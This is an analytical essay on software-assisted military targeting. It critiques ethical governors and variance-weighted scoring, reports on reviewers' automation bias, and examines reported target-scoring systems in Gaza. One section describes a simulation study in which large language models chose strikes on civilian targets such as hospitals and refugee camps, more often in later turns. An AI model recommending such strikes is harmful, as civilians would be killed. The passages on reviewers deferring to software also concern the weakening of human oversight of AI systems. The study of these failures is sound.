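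Removing fear would leave other causes of wrongful engagements in place. In 2003, Patriot software with overly broad criteria classified a British jet as a missile. Arkin thought robots could also avoid scenario fulfilment, which he considered one cause of the Flight 655 disaster. But if Admiral Crowe was right that the crew's main errors did not decide the outcome, a robot that read every instrument correctly and followed the same rules might have fired too.

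There was also no robot record to compare with the survey of troops. The governor's demonstrations took the hardest inputs as given: who was a combatant, where the civilians were and how much the target mattered. The team called accurate identification a major assumption of the research, and Arkin listed it among the "daunting problems" still to solve.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Noel Sharkey doubted that software could be programmed to tell civilians from combatants, because there is no adequate definition of a civilian to translate into code. A camera may detect a rifle, but the person carrying it may be a farmer or a watchman. Whether that person is taking a direct part in the fighting depends on what they are doing and why.

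The governor is also a weaker check than it appears because it relies largely on the same perception software as the program that proposes the attack. Arkin's team wanted it to provide a second check before an attack, but if the software mistakes a wedding party for a group of soldiers, the governor assesses the attack using the same error. The design also allows for outside intelligence, which would help if it came from a separate source.

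Critics divide proportionality into an easy problem, finding the weapon and position that would harm the fewest bystanders, and a hard one, deciding whether the target justifies any bystander deaths. Software may well solve the easy problem better than a person in a hurry. Arkin's governor leaves the hard one to whoever filled in the table and assigned the necessity level. A level that the staff set in the morning may also be wrong by the afternoon, like an air-defence threshold that nobody resets as the enemy's air force disappears.

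Doing better than soldiers might not be enough to make such robots acceptable. In an online survey for Arkin's project, 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. The typical respondent was a young, educated man who liked robots, so the sample was unlikely to be biased against them. The philosophical article *Robots and Respect* argues that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but still defends the intuition that something is wrong with such targeting.

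### Weights taken from simulations

Arkin's table set out how much civilian harm a given military gain could justify, in a form a commander could read and change. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, tried to derive this trade-off from data. In their scenario, a commander's computers simulate too many possible operations for a person to judge each one. People would design the ethical scores beforehand and choose from a shortlist afterwards, but the software would need weights to combine the scores and produce that shortlist. They assume that someone has already found acceptable ways to measure each ethical attribute.

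In the example, an autonomous weapon faces approaching armoured vehicles in two types of scenario. Each run receives a score for force protection, which represents the military gain from firing, and another for proportionality, where a higher score makes firing more acceptable. The researchers did not run a real simulation. They drew 300 scores for each combination from a statistical distribution, with these results:

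| | Force protection: average (variance) | Proportionality: average (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2 | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |

The software multiplies each average by its weight and adds the two results. Commanders should prefer to use the weapon in the scenario with the higher total. That is scenario 1 if force protection gets more than about 46% of the weight, and scenario 2 if it gets less.

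Akay and colleagues proposed three ways to set the weights based on the variances, which measure how much the scores differ from run to run. Each method first calculates how an attribute's variance divides between the scenarios. The shares are 74% and 26% for force protection, and 20% and 80% for proportionality. The entropy method weights an attribute by the entropy of this division, a measure of how even it is. The expert method gives an attribute more weight the further its division is from one that an expert supplied in advance. The relative method compares each attribute's entropy with that of the others.

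| Method | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Total, scenario 1 | Total, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Relative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The expert's input reverses the ranking, which the researchers took as evidence that human judgement is important. But proportionality received 93% of the weight because the expert had expected its variance to divide 10% to 90% and in the data it divided 20% to 80%, not because the expert judged it 13 times as important as force protection. An exact prediction would have given proportionality a weight of zero.

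The entropy method's designers argue that an attribute deserves less weight if its variance is similar for every course of action. But their formula gives such an attribute the most weight, because entropy is highest when the variance divides evenly. When there are only two attributes, the relative method always gives them equal weights, whatever the data.

Better formulas could correct these faults, but variance would still be a poor substitute for a moral judgement. Akay and colleagues write that casualties that stay high in every scenario contribute less to the decision and should count for less. A figure that is the same for every option cannot help anyone choose among them, but it may be the best reason to reject them all. If every plan for capturing a town would kill about 500 civilians, the commander needs to consider whether to attack the town. The researchers suggest that an autonomous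 weapon could use their method to decide whether to fire, which is also a decision about whether to attack at all.

They acknowledge that variance and moral importance differ, but answer that the commander has already approved the scores, including their ranges, so the moral judgement is built in. That sounds like a reason to add up the approved scores unchanged. Reweighting them by variance alters the exchange rate the commander approved, and a different mix of simulated situations would alter it again.

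### Language models choosing targets

A large language model can recommend an attack without assigning explicit weights to military gain and civilian harm. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a chat assistant that would help an operator identify targets while "implicitly considering" rules of engagement. The operator would make the final decision. Researchers can't read an implicit rule as they could read Arkin's table, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

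In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) simulated 90 crises, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each crisis was an air conflict among six fictional countries over 14 turns, with the same model controlling all six. On every turn, each country could take three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The scenario was the same each time except for its setting, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

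The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, among them a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall counted the dual-use and civilian strikes and gave each type a casualty value, which was the average number of civilian casualties in three real attacks of that type. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

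| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, so Llama chose a civilian target about 1.4% of the time if the countries used all their actions. At that rate, 14 of every 1,000 recommendations would be for such strikes, though a competent officer should almost never propose a hospital or a refugee camp as a target.

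Only the gap between Llama and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant, so some of the other differences between models may be due to chance. The region made little difference to civilian strikes, but the timing mattered more. The average casualty value of the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, a change that a test with a single question per model would not have detected.

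The average can also mislead, because it covers only dual-use and civilian strikes. A model that attacked one railway station, with a value of 30, would have an average of 30. If it then attacked ten bridges, its average would fall to about 7 while its total rose to 80. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, although bombing a weapons factory can kill people who live next to it. The benchmark is therefore better at detecting attacks on the wrong kind of target than at measuring how a model weighs a lawful target against the people around it.

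Drinkall gave several reasons for caution. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. Armed forces may also use models that developers have retrained for military work. No human players faced the same choices, so the results cannot show whether officers would have done better. All three companies have since replaced these models, and the percentages should not be taken as estimates for their successors. A staff considering a current model could run the same simulations on it, preferably with officers playing some of them for comparison.

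### Why the best option looks better than it is

Any program that picks the best-scoring option has to rank the options by estimates, and estimates contain errors. The option with the lowest estimated harm may be the least harmful, but it is also likely to be one whose harm the program has underestimated. Decision analysts call this selection error the optimizer's curse, and it arises however the program weighs harm against gain.

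In a hypothetical case, there are ten ways to attack a target, and each would actually kill five civilians. The estimates of deaths are right on average, but their errors are independent and have a standard deviation (roughly their typical size) of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 1.9. If the limit is three deaths, the attack will usually go ahead, although none of the ten options should have passed.

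A more thorough search makes the error larger:

| Options compared | Average of the lowest estimate | True deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 100 | about 0 | 5 |

Arkin's governor compares every firing position for a weapon, so it could easily reach the last row. The two demonstrations would not have revealed the problem, because the software had the correct positions of the hospital, the apartments and the taxi.

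The error grows again if the program also estimates military gain. Suppose each of ten attacks has a true gain of 5 and a true harm of 5 on a common scale, and both estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. None of the attacks is worth making, but the one with the best estimates will appear, on average, to have a gain about 4.4 greater than its harm.

One remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average for similar attacks, and to shrink unreliable estimates the most. In the example with ten identical options, all the variation is error, so the correct adjustment moves every estimate back to 5. If the true harm varied between options as much as the errors did, the adjustment would move each estimate halfway to 5. An estimate of 1.9 would become about 3.5, which is above the limit of three.

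Shrinking estimates toward the average can also change which option ranks first. Suppose strikes on houses in an area kill five civilians on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Analysts have watched one house for days and estimate that a strike would kill three civilians, with a typical error of 0.5. Nobody has watched a second house, and a rough calculation gives two deaths, with a typical error of 4. The adjusted estimates are about 3.1 deaths for the first house and 4.4 for the second. A program that minimizes expected civilian deaths would therefore choose the first house, but without the adjustment it would choose the second.

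To make these adjustments, a staff needs records that match predicted deaths with actual ones, which by Garlasco's account the Pentagon seldom had.

A staff without such records can reassess the chosen option using new evidence, ideally with analysts who have not seen the first figure. In the example with ten options, the new estimate would average 5. The staff should replace the old estimate with the new one, because averaging the two would give about 3.5 and keep half of the error.

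The staff should also avoid working down the list until an option passes. A fresh estimate for an attack that would kill five people still falls below three about 16% of the time. If the staff checked all ten options, at least one would wrongly pass about 82% of the time.

The two remedies differ when all the estimates share an error, for instance because they rely on a census taken before thousands of refugees arrived. Shrinking the estimates towards an average would still leave out the refugees. A new count from surveillance could include them, as long as the analysts did not rely on the same census.

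### Harms that the score leaves out

Even perfect estimates can lead to a bad choice if the score omits something. The program then treats the missing harm as free, and will accept any amount of it for a small improvement in what the score includes. Suppose the score counts only people killed by the explosion, and one of two plans would also cut off a town's clean water:

| Plan | Deaths from the explosion | Later deaths from dirty water | Total deaths |
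|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The program chooses plan B. A human planner who considered only the explosion would make the same mistake if they came across a plan like B. They may never do so when comparing three plans, but a program that searches thousands will find one if it exists.

The taxi in Arkin's simulation shows how a search can move harm from one group to another. The governor ruled out damage to the hospital and the apartment building, which moved the bomb towards the taxi. The program included the harm to the taxi in its calculation and classed it as acceptable. If its sensors had missed the taxi, the same position would have appeared to endanger no civilians.

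Existing military methods for estimating civilian casualties leave out a good deal, so a program searching for the lowest estimate could select a dangerous attack. The American estimate, for example, omits the dangers of striking near a busy road or an ammunition store, so minimizing it would not lead a program to avoid either.

Designers can add the missing harms to the score and prohibit those that are hard to measure. A rule against damaging waterworks, for example, would have ruled out plan B. But both methods require someone to think of the harm first. To find others, reviewers could fully examine random samples of the plans the program chose and the plans it rejected. If damage to water supplies were far more common among the chosen plans, the score would probably be rewarding it.

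Akay and colleagues would leave it to the commander to apply unmeasurable principles to the final shortlist. By then, the software has discarded nearly every plan based on its scores. If all the plans on the shortlist score well because they cause harm that the scores ignore, the commander can reject them but has no better plan to choose. Including a few lower-scoring plans that work differently would give the commander something to compare them with.

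## Experiments on people who review a machine's advice to fire

Armed forces that use software to propose targets usually answer concerns about its errors by pointing out that a person has the final say. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," wrote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, in a March 2026 statement quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). How much this protects anyone depends on how often that person notices the software's errors. Reviewers may accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

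### The arithmetic of review

Suppose software recommends 1,000 attacks and 100 of the targets are wrong. A reviewer who examines every case independently and catches 80% of the errors leaves 20 wrong targets, or 2% of the total. A reviewer who examines only one case in ten and accepts the software's advice on the rest catches eight errors and leaves 92, or 9.2%. In both cases, the official record would show that a person approved every attack.

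| Reviewer | Wrong targets attacked | Right targets rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Checks every case, catches 80% of errors | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Checks one case in ten, catches 80% of errors there | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| Checks every case, catches 80% of errors, rejects 10% of good advice | 20 | 90 | 110 |

The reviewer in the last row makes more mistakes than the software would alone, because there are nine good recommendations for every bad one. The reviewer may still be worth having. If missing a right target counts as one unit of harm and attacking a wrong one counts as nine, the reviewer's 110 mistakes add up to 270 units, compared with 900 if nobody reviewed the list.

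The 80% figure assumes the reviewer has some independent evidence. If half of 100 errors come from a false intelligence report that the reviewer also believes, catching 80% of the others still leaves 60 wrong targets. A reviewer who sees only the software's proposals also can't notice an enemy the software overlooked.

### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how readily people abandon their own judgement when a machine disagrees. Participants played a drone operator over 12 rounds. In each round they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a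 missile.

The robot told participants beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The researchers had programmed it to disagree with them in half the rounds, regardless of the correct answer.

| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
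| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. If someone is right 65% of the time and a robot contradicts them at random, the robot is right in only 35% of those disagreements, so following it is worse than guessing.

When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident in it, although the agreement gave them no information. A reviewer's confidence after consulting a machine is therefore poor evidence that the two have checked each other. When the robot disagreed, participants were somewhat less likely to change their answer if they had first identified civilians than if they had first identified enemies, which is the safer tendency. The robot's appearance and manner made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 65% of disagreements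 with a plain machine that displayed text and 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that people could have inferred from so much disagreement that the robot was faulty, but that would have been difficult. A participant who is right 65% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time should expect to disagree with it in about five of the 12 rounds, and the actual number was six. Given that belief, it was also sensible to follow the robot, because it would be right in about 68% of disagreements. The online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence, as nobody told them during the task whether any answer was right.

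The researchers did not recruit a military sample and said that the task did not resemble real military procedures. Participants had to rely on their memory of a brief image, whereas an officer in a targeting cell, the team that prepares and checks strikes, can usually replay the video or ask for another source. Participants also received no feedback, which was more realistic, since an officer who approves a strike may never learn whether the target was correct.

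### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide. They then usually received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

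The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. After receiving AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as aversion among beginners, overconfidence among people with a little knowledge, and better judgement among the well informed. But the curve includes changes towards both right and wrong answers, so the low rate among the best informed could mean that they rejected more bad advice or more good advice.

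*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public.

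The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, so skill probably does not explain all of it. The researchers suspect that military training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

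Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice. This figure is misleading because it appears to include every round in which the advice was right and the participant did not change their answer, even if that answer already matched the advice. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, nearly nine-tenths of the rounds counted as aversion for them were ones in which they kept a correct answer that matched the advice.

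The same problem affects the 8%, because some cadets who received wrong advice had already given the wrong answer. Leaving those rounds out would raise the figure to roughly 10%, still far below the 58% and 67% in the robot experiments. The most likely reason is that the cadets could check the advice against what they had seen of the aircraft, while Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory to check it against. Even the public, whose practice scores were much weaker than the cadets', seems to have resisted wrong advice better than Holbrook's participants.

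### Knowing how reliable an aid is

Armies have worked for decades on a simpler kind of advice, in which a soldier or gunner sends a microwave or laser signal at a possible target and equipment on a friendly one replies. As with the aircraft transponders in the Patriot cases, getting no reply does not prove that the target is an enemy.

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), a laboratory study prompted by these devices, compared automated aids that were right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Those figures show why users need to know an aid's reliability. Suppose a soldier is right 75% of the time without help and is equally likely to have any of the three aids. The soldier could always ignore the aid, always obey it, or obey it only when it is more reliable than unaided judgement:

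| Aid is right | Always ignore it | Always obey it | Obey only the better aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% of the time | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% of the time | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| Average accuracy | 75% | 75% | 80% |

A soldier can follow the third policy only by knowing which aid is in use. A soldier who also knows which individual cases are hard could do better. In Canadian experiments with a simulated rifle-mounted aid, people matched their reliance on the aid more closely to its reliability when the researchers told them how reliable it was.

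*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* found that how reliable an aid must be to do more good than harm varies considerably with the task. The conditions that changed people's performance had less effect on their trust in the aid, so they may not have noticed whether it was helping. An army should therefore measure soldiers' accuracy with and without an aid instead of asking them whether they find it useful.

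A description of an aid's reliability helps only if it is true. In the aircraft experiments, the researchers made two kinds of adviser equally accurate, but told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that testing was still under way. The cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from the first kind of adviser and 4.6% from the second. The description gave them no useful information, though Kahn and colleagues regard the difference as well-calibrated trust. A contractor's sales claim could influence a real staff in the same way.

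### Serving personnel and realistic tools

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the experiment closest to a real targeting cell. They built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested its effect on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The personnel approved strikes more readily if an intelligence officer, not a program, had supplied the information, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information eliminated this difference, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

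Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, concludes that the experiment found no automation bias. He warns that it is a single study with clear limitations, but criticises other legal scholars for assuming that officers approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny. His evidence seriously challenges that assumption, because the participants and the interface were much more realistic than those in earlier work.

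The comparison between human and AI advice does not show that the participants would have caught the software's errors, because people can trust both too much. Suppose a reviewer approves 80 of 100 strikes proposed by officers and 70 of 100 proposed by software. By this measure the reviewer is averse to the software, but if only 50 of the software's targets were correct, the reviewer still approved at least 20 wrong ones. The cadets changed their answers almost equally often after human and AI advice. The greater danger may be that people defer to any confident adviser, and software can give far more advice than a human analyst can.

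Other military research has also found people reluctant to use a machine's advice. The Australian Army Research Centre reports on simulations in which researchers recorded what participants did when making decisions about lethal force. The findings suggested that people sometimes give no weight to an AI tool's data, although most researchers assume they will at least consider it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, several participants said they did not trust a computer's morals, and none described following its advice blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than recorded behaviour, because people may not know how much advice has influenced them.

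Rejecting sound advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite Iran Air Flight 655, saying that the crew rejected the Aegis system's identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The Navy's inquiry does not support that account, since Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. A better example would be a crew that overruled a correct identification because they distrusted the machine.

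The US Air Force has tested newer planning software with serving battle managers. By its own account of one exercise, the best software produced viable plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people working without it. The exercise compared the quality and speed of plans, and the reported results do not include how often an officer caught a bad plan. The Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in an earlier exercise, two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Spending one minute on each solution from one company would take a reviewer more than 100 hours, so in practice a person would examine only the few that the software ranked highest.

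### Conditions that help or harm a reviewer

Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists were doing their usual work and had the evidence in front of them. A targeting officer who sees ten good recommendations in the first week could be just as poorly prepared to catch an error in the eleventh.

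A machine's good record may make reviewers less careful, but a more reliable machine can still be safer. If software errs in 10% of cases and an alert reviewer catches 80% of its errors, errors remain in 2% of cases. If better software errs in 1% of cases and a complacent reviewer catches only 20% of its errors, they remain in 0.8%. The second arrangement is safer, though almost all of the safety comes from the software. If the enemy changes tactics and the better software's error rate rises to 10%, the complacent reviewer will let through errors in 8% of cases.

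As a precaution, Holbrook and colleagues suggest having reviewers judge the evidence and record an answer before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. Participants in their experiments did answer first and still changed their minds most of the time, so answering first probably works only when people have good evidence to judge. The recorded answers would also show how often the reviewer and the machine agreed independently. If the reviewer sees the recommendation first, agreement may only mean that the reviewer copied it.

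Explanations can help a reviewer find an error, or just make the advice more persuasive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had people check factual claims in cases where an AI model was unsure. The model was right 60% of the time, and people working alone were right 69%. Showing people the model's verdict with its reasoning or stated confidence led them to rely on it too much. Showing them two opposing arguments seemed to reduce this overreliance. So the greater detail that made Israeli personnel more willing to accept the software's advice may have improved their decisions, or it may only have raised their opinion of the software. An experiment could test this only if some of the recommendations were known to be wrong.

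Another approach is to give people part of the problem and withhold the machine's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right but did not clearly raise it when the model was wrong. The researchers did not find this imbalance when people worked on smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. In targeting, one analyst could count the people in a video and another could check who owned the house, without either knowing what the software concluded.

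Both approaches take time. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time and a more obscured view, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Seven seconds to identify one silhouette is also weak evidence of how long an officer needs to check a person's identity, the source of the intelligence and the presence of civilians. According to press reports, which other accounts dispute, some reviews in Gaza took about 20 seconds.

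Making reviewers responsible for the decision does not always stop them from deferring to the machine. Holbrook's participants knew that the decision was theirs and deferred anyway. Officers also have a reason to defer that students in a laboratory lack, because an officer who approves a wrong target can say that the system recommended it, but one who overrules the system and lets an enemy escape has made a conspicuous personal mistake. Kahn and colleagues add that staff may be following procedures that call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants. In that case, blaming the operator would overlook the role of the senior officers who wrote the procedure.

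Most of this evidence comes from people who do not review targets for a living. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on human reliance on AI, found that most studies used novices and about a third used simulated AI. Military samples can also be very small. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) used unusually realistic live-fire scenarios but tested only 12 soldiers. An armed force could get better evidence by mixing old cases with known answers into its reviewers' daily work, including some that the software got wrong. The share of those errors that reviewers caught would replace the invented 80%.

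Even good review may not offset a large increase in the number of targets. Shereshevsky imagines a traditional staff that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If 10% of the staff's targets are wrong, it makes 10 errors a year. The AI system would generate 18,250 targets a year, and if careful review reduced its errors to 2%, 365 wrong targets would remain. Shereshevsky worries more about the 17,885 correct ones. A reviewer checking whether each one was lawful might have no reason to reject any of them, although an army without the software would never have found most of them.

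## Target lists and casualty limits in Gaza

Shereshevsky's imagined jump from 100 targets a year to 50 a day resembles one that Israel has reported. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the old methods produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while new software produced 100 in a single day in May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that he was counting proposed targets, not strikes.

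On 7 October 2023, armed groups led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with an air campaign that needed targets much faster than analysts had ever supplied them. By mid-December, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

### Anonymous officers and official denials

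Most of the public evidence about how the military chose these targets comes from people who spoke anonymously. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with Local Call, relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with the software during the war. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* says that The New York Times reviewed dozens of military documents for its December 2024 investigation and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and others, including more than 25 who had been involved in approving strikes.

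The reports describe three programs. The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, Lavender rates people, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts an officer when a listed person enters a particular place, often his home.

In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine every target independently.

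The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by a senior officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, and said that officers then chose the threshold. Human Rights Watch (2024) believed he was describing either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, but could not document when or where the military had used its tools in the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully test the anonymous claims either unless the military gives them access to its systems.

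### From a score to a target

According to the six officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers supplied data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software looked for people with similar characteristics. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 gives examples of what might raise a score: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often.

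War can make such clues useless. Suppose that in peacetime 30% of militants and 5% of other people have recently moved house. A recent move then multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by six. If bombing and evacuation orders drive 80% of both groups from their homes, a recent move no longer changes the odds, but software that keeps the old weight would raise the scores of most of the population.

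Human Rights Watch thinks the method was probably positive-unlabelled learning, in which the software trains on data about people already marked as militants and a much larger group whose status is unconfirmed. Developers don't need to compile a list of proven civilians for this method, but without one they can't directly measure how often the software flags a civilian.

Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 people. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on this data would treat civil defence workers as correct matches.

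A person then checked each name. One officer said that for junior targets the check took about 20 seconds and established only that the target was a man, on the assumption that the armed wings had no women. He thought he added only "a stamp of approval". In its reply, the IDF described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate.

This brief check that the target was male would catch some mistakes, since any woman on the list was probably there in error. But the same officer said that most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the check could not detect those.

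### What "90% accurate" could mean

About two weeks into the war, according to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the list. No independent party has audited the figure.

A claim of 90% accuracy can mean very different things. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group, and a classifier finds 27,000 of them. The number of other people on the list depends on what the 90% measures:

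| What the 90% measures | People on the list | Share who are not members |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the list who are members | 30,000 | 10% |
| Share of members found, if 1% of other adults are wrongly flagged | 36,700 | 26% |
| Share of members and of other adults classified correctly | 124,000 | 78% |

In the middle row, the base rate is only 3%, so wrongly flagging 1% of the other 970,000 people adds 9,700 names to the list.

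The check that +972's sources described fits the top row, because the staff examined people already on the list. On a list of 37,000, a 10% error rate means about 3,700 people with no affiliation. Sample size was probably not the check's main weakness, because with 300 names, chance alone would rarely shift the result by more than about 3.5 percentage points.

How the staff decided who was affiliated matters more. If they consulted the same phone records as the software, they would have confirmed many of its mistakes. Affiliation with Hamas is also broader than membership of its armed wing, because Hamas ran Gaza's government. If one in ten of the people they confirmed as affiliated had been a police officer or a civil defence worker, only 81% of the list would have been fighters.

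### Lowering the cut-off

The cut-off score changed during the war. An officer told +972 that on days when no targets scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He said commanders constantly pressed for more targets, and that at times a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police and civil defence workers.

If higher scores really do indicate likelier members, each reduction adds people who are less likely to be members than those already on the list. The middle row below is the classifier that finds 90% of members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The higher cut-off finds 60% and wrongly flags 0.2%, while the lower one finds 95% and wrongly flags 3%:

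| Cut-off | People on the list | Non-members in the whole list | Non-members among those just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,940 | 10% | – |
| Middle | 36,700 | 26% | 46% |
| Low | 57,600 | 51% | 93% |

A sample taken at the high cut-off would show 90% accuracy. If officers then moved to the middle cut-off, they could keep quoting that figure even though nearly half the people they had just added were not members. To judge whether to lower the cut-off, they would need a sample of only the names that lowering it would add.

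A shortage of targets is also a poor reason for lowering it, because it changes neither of the losses that set the engagement threshold.

### Finding the target and counting the people around him

Officers told +972 that the army often bombed junior militants at home because they were easiest to find there. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but did not confirm further technical details. It warned that phone data cannot reliably show that a particular person is in a particular building.

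The information could also be hours old. According to the later parts of the +972 investigation, which Green Social Thought republished, one target was at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, but two other families were inside. Three officers said they had witnessed a strike on a private home when the intended target was absent.

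To estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, staff had to know how many people were in the building. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes how the military reportedly divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its prewar level. If half the residents of a sector seemed to have left, staff assumed that half the residents of every building there had left too, so a house that used to hold ten people would count as holding five.

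Phones without power or signal made a sector look emptier than it was, and small children have no phones. Human Rights Watch found what seemed to be part of the underlying data on an Israeli military website, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, cites a Washington Post report that software cleared strikes on 50 buildings in northern Gaza if less than 25% of the area's population seemed to remain. An area of 20,000 people could meet that condition with 4,800 still there.

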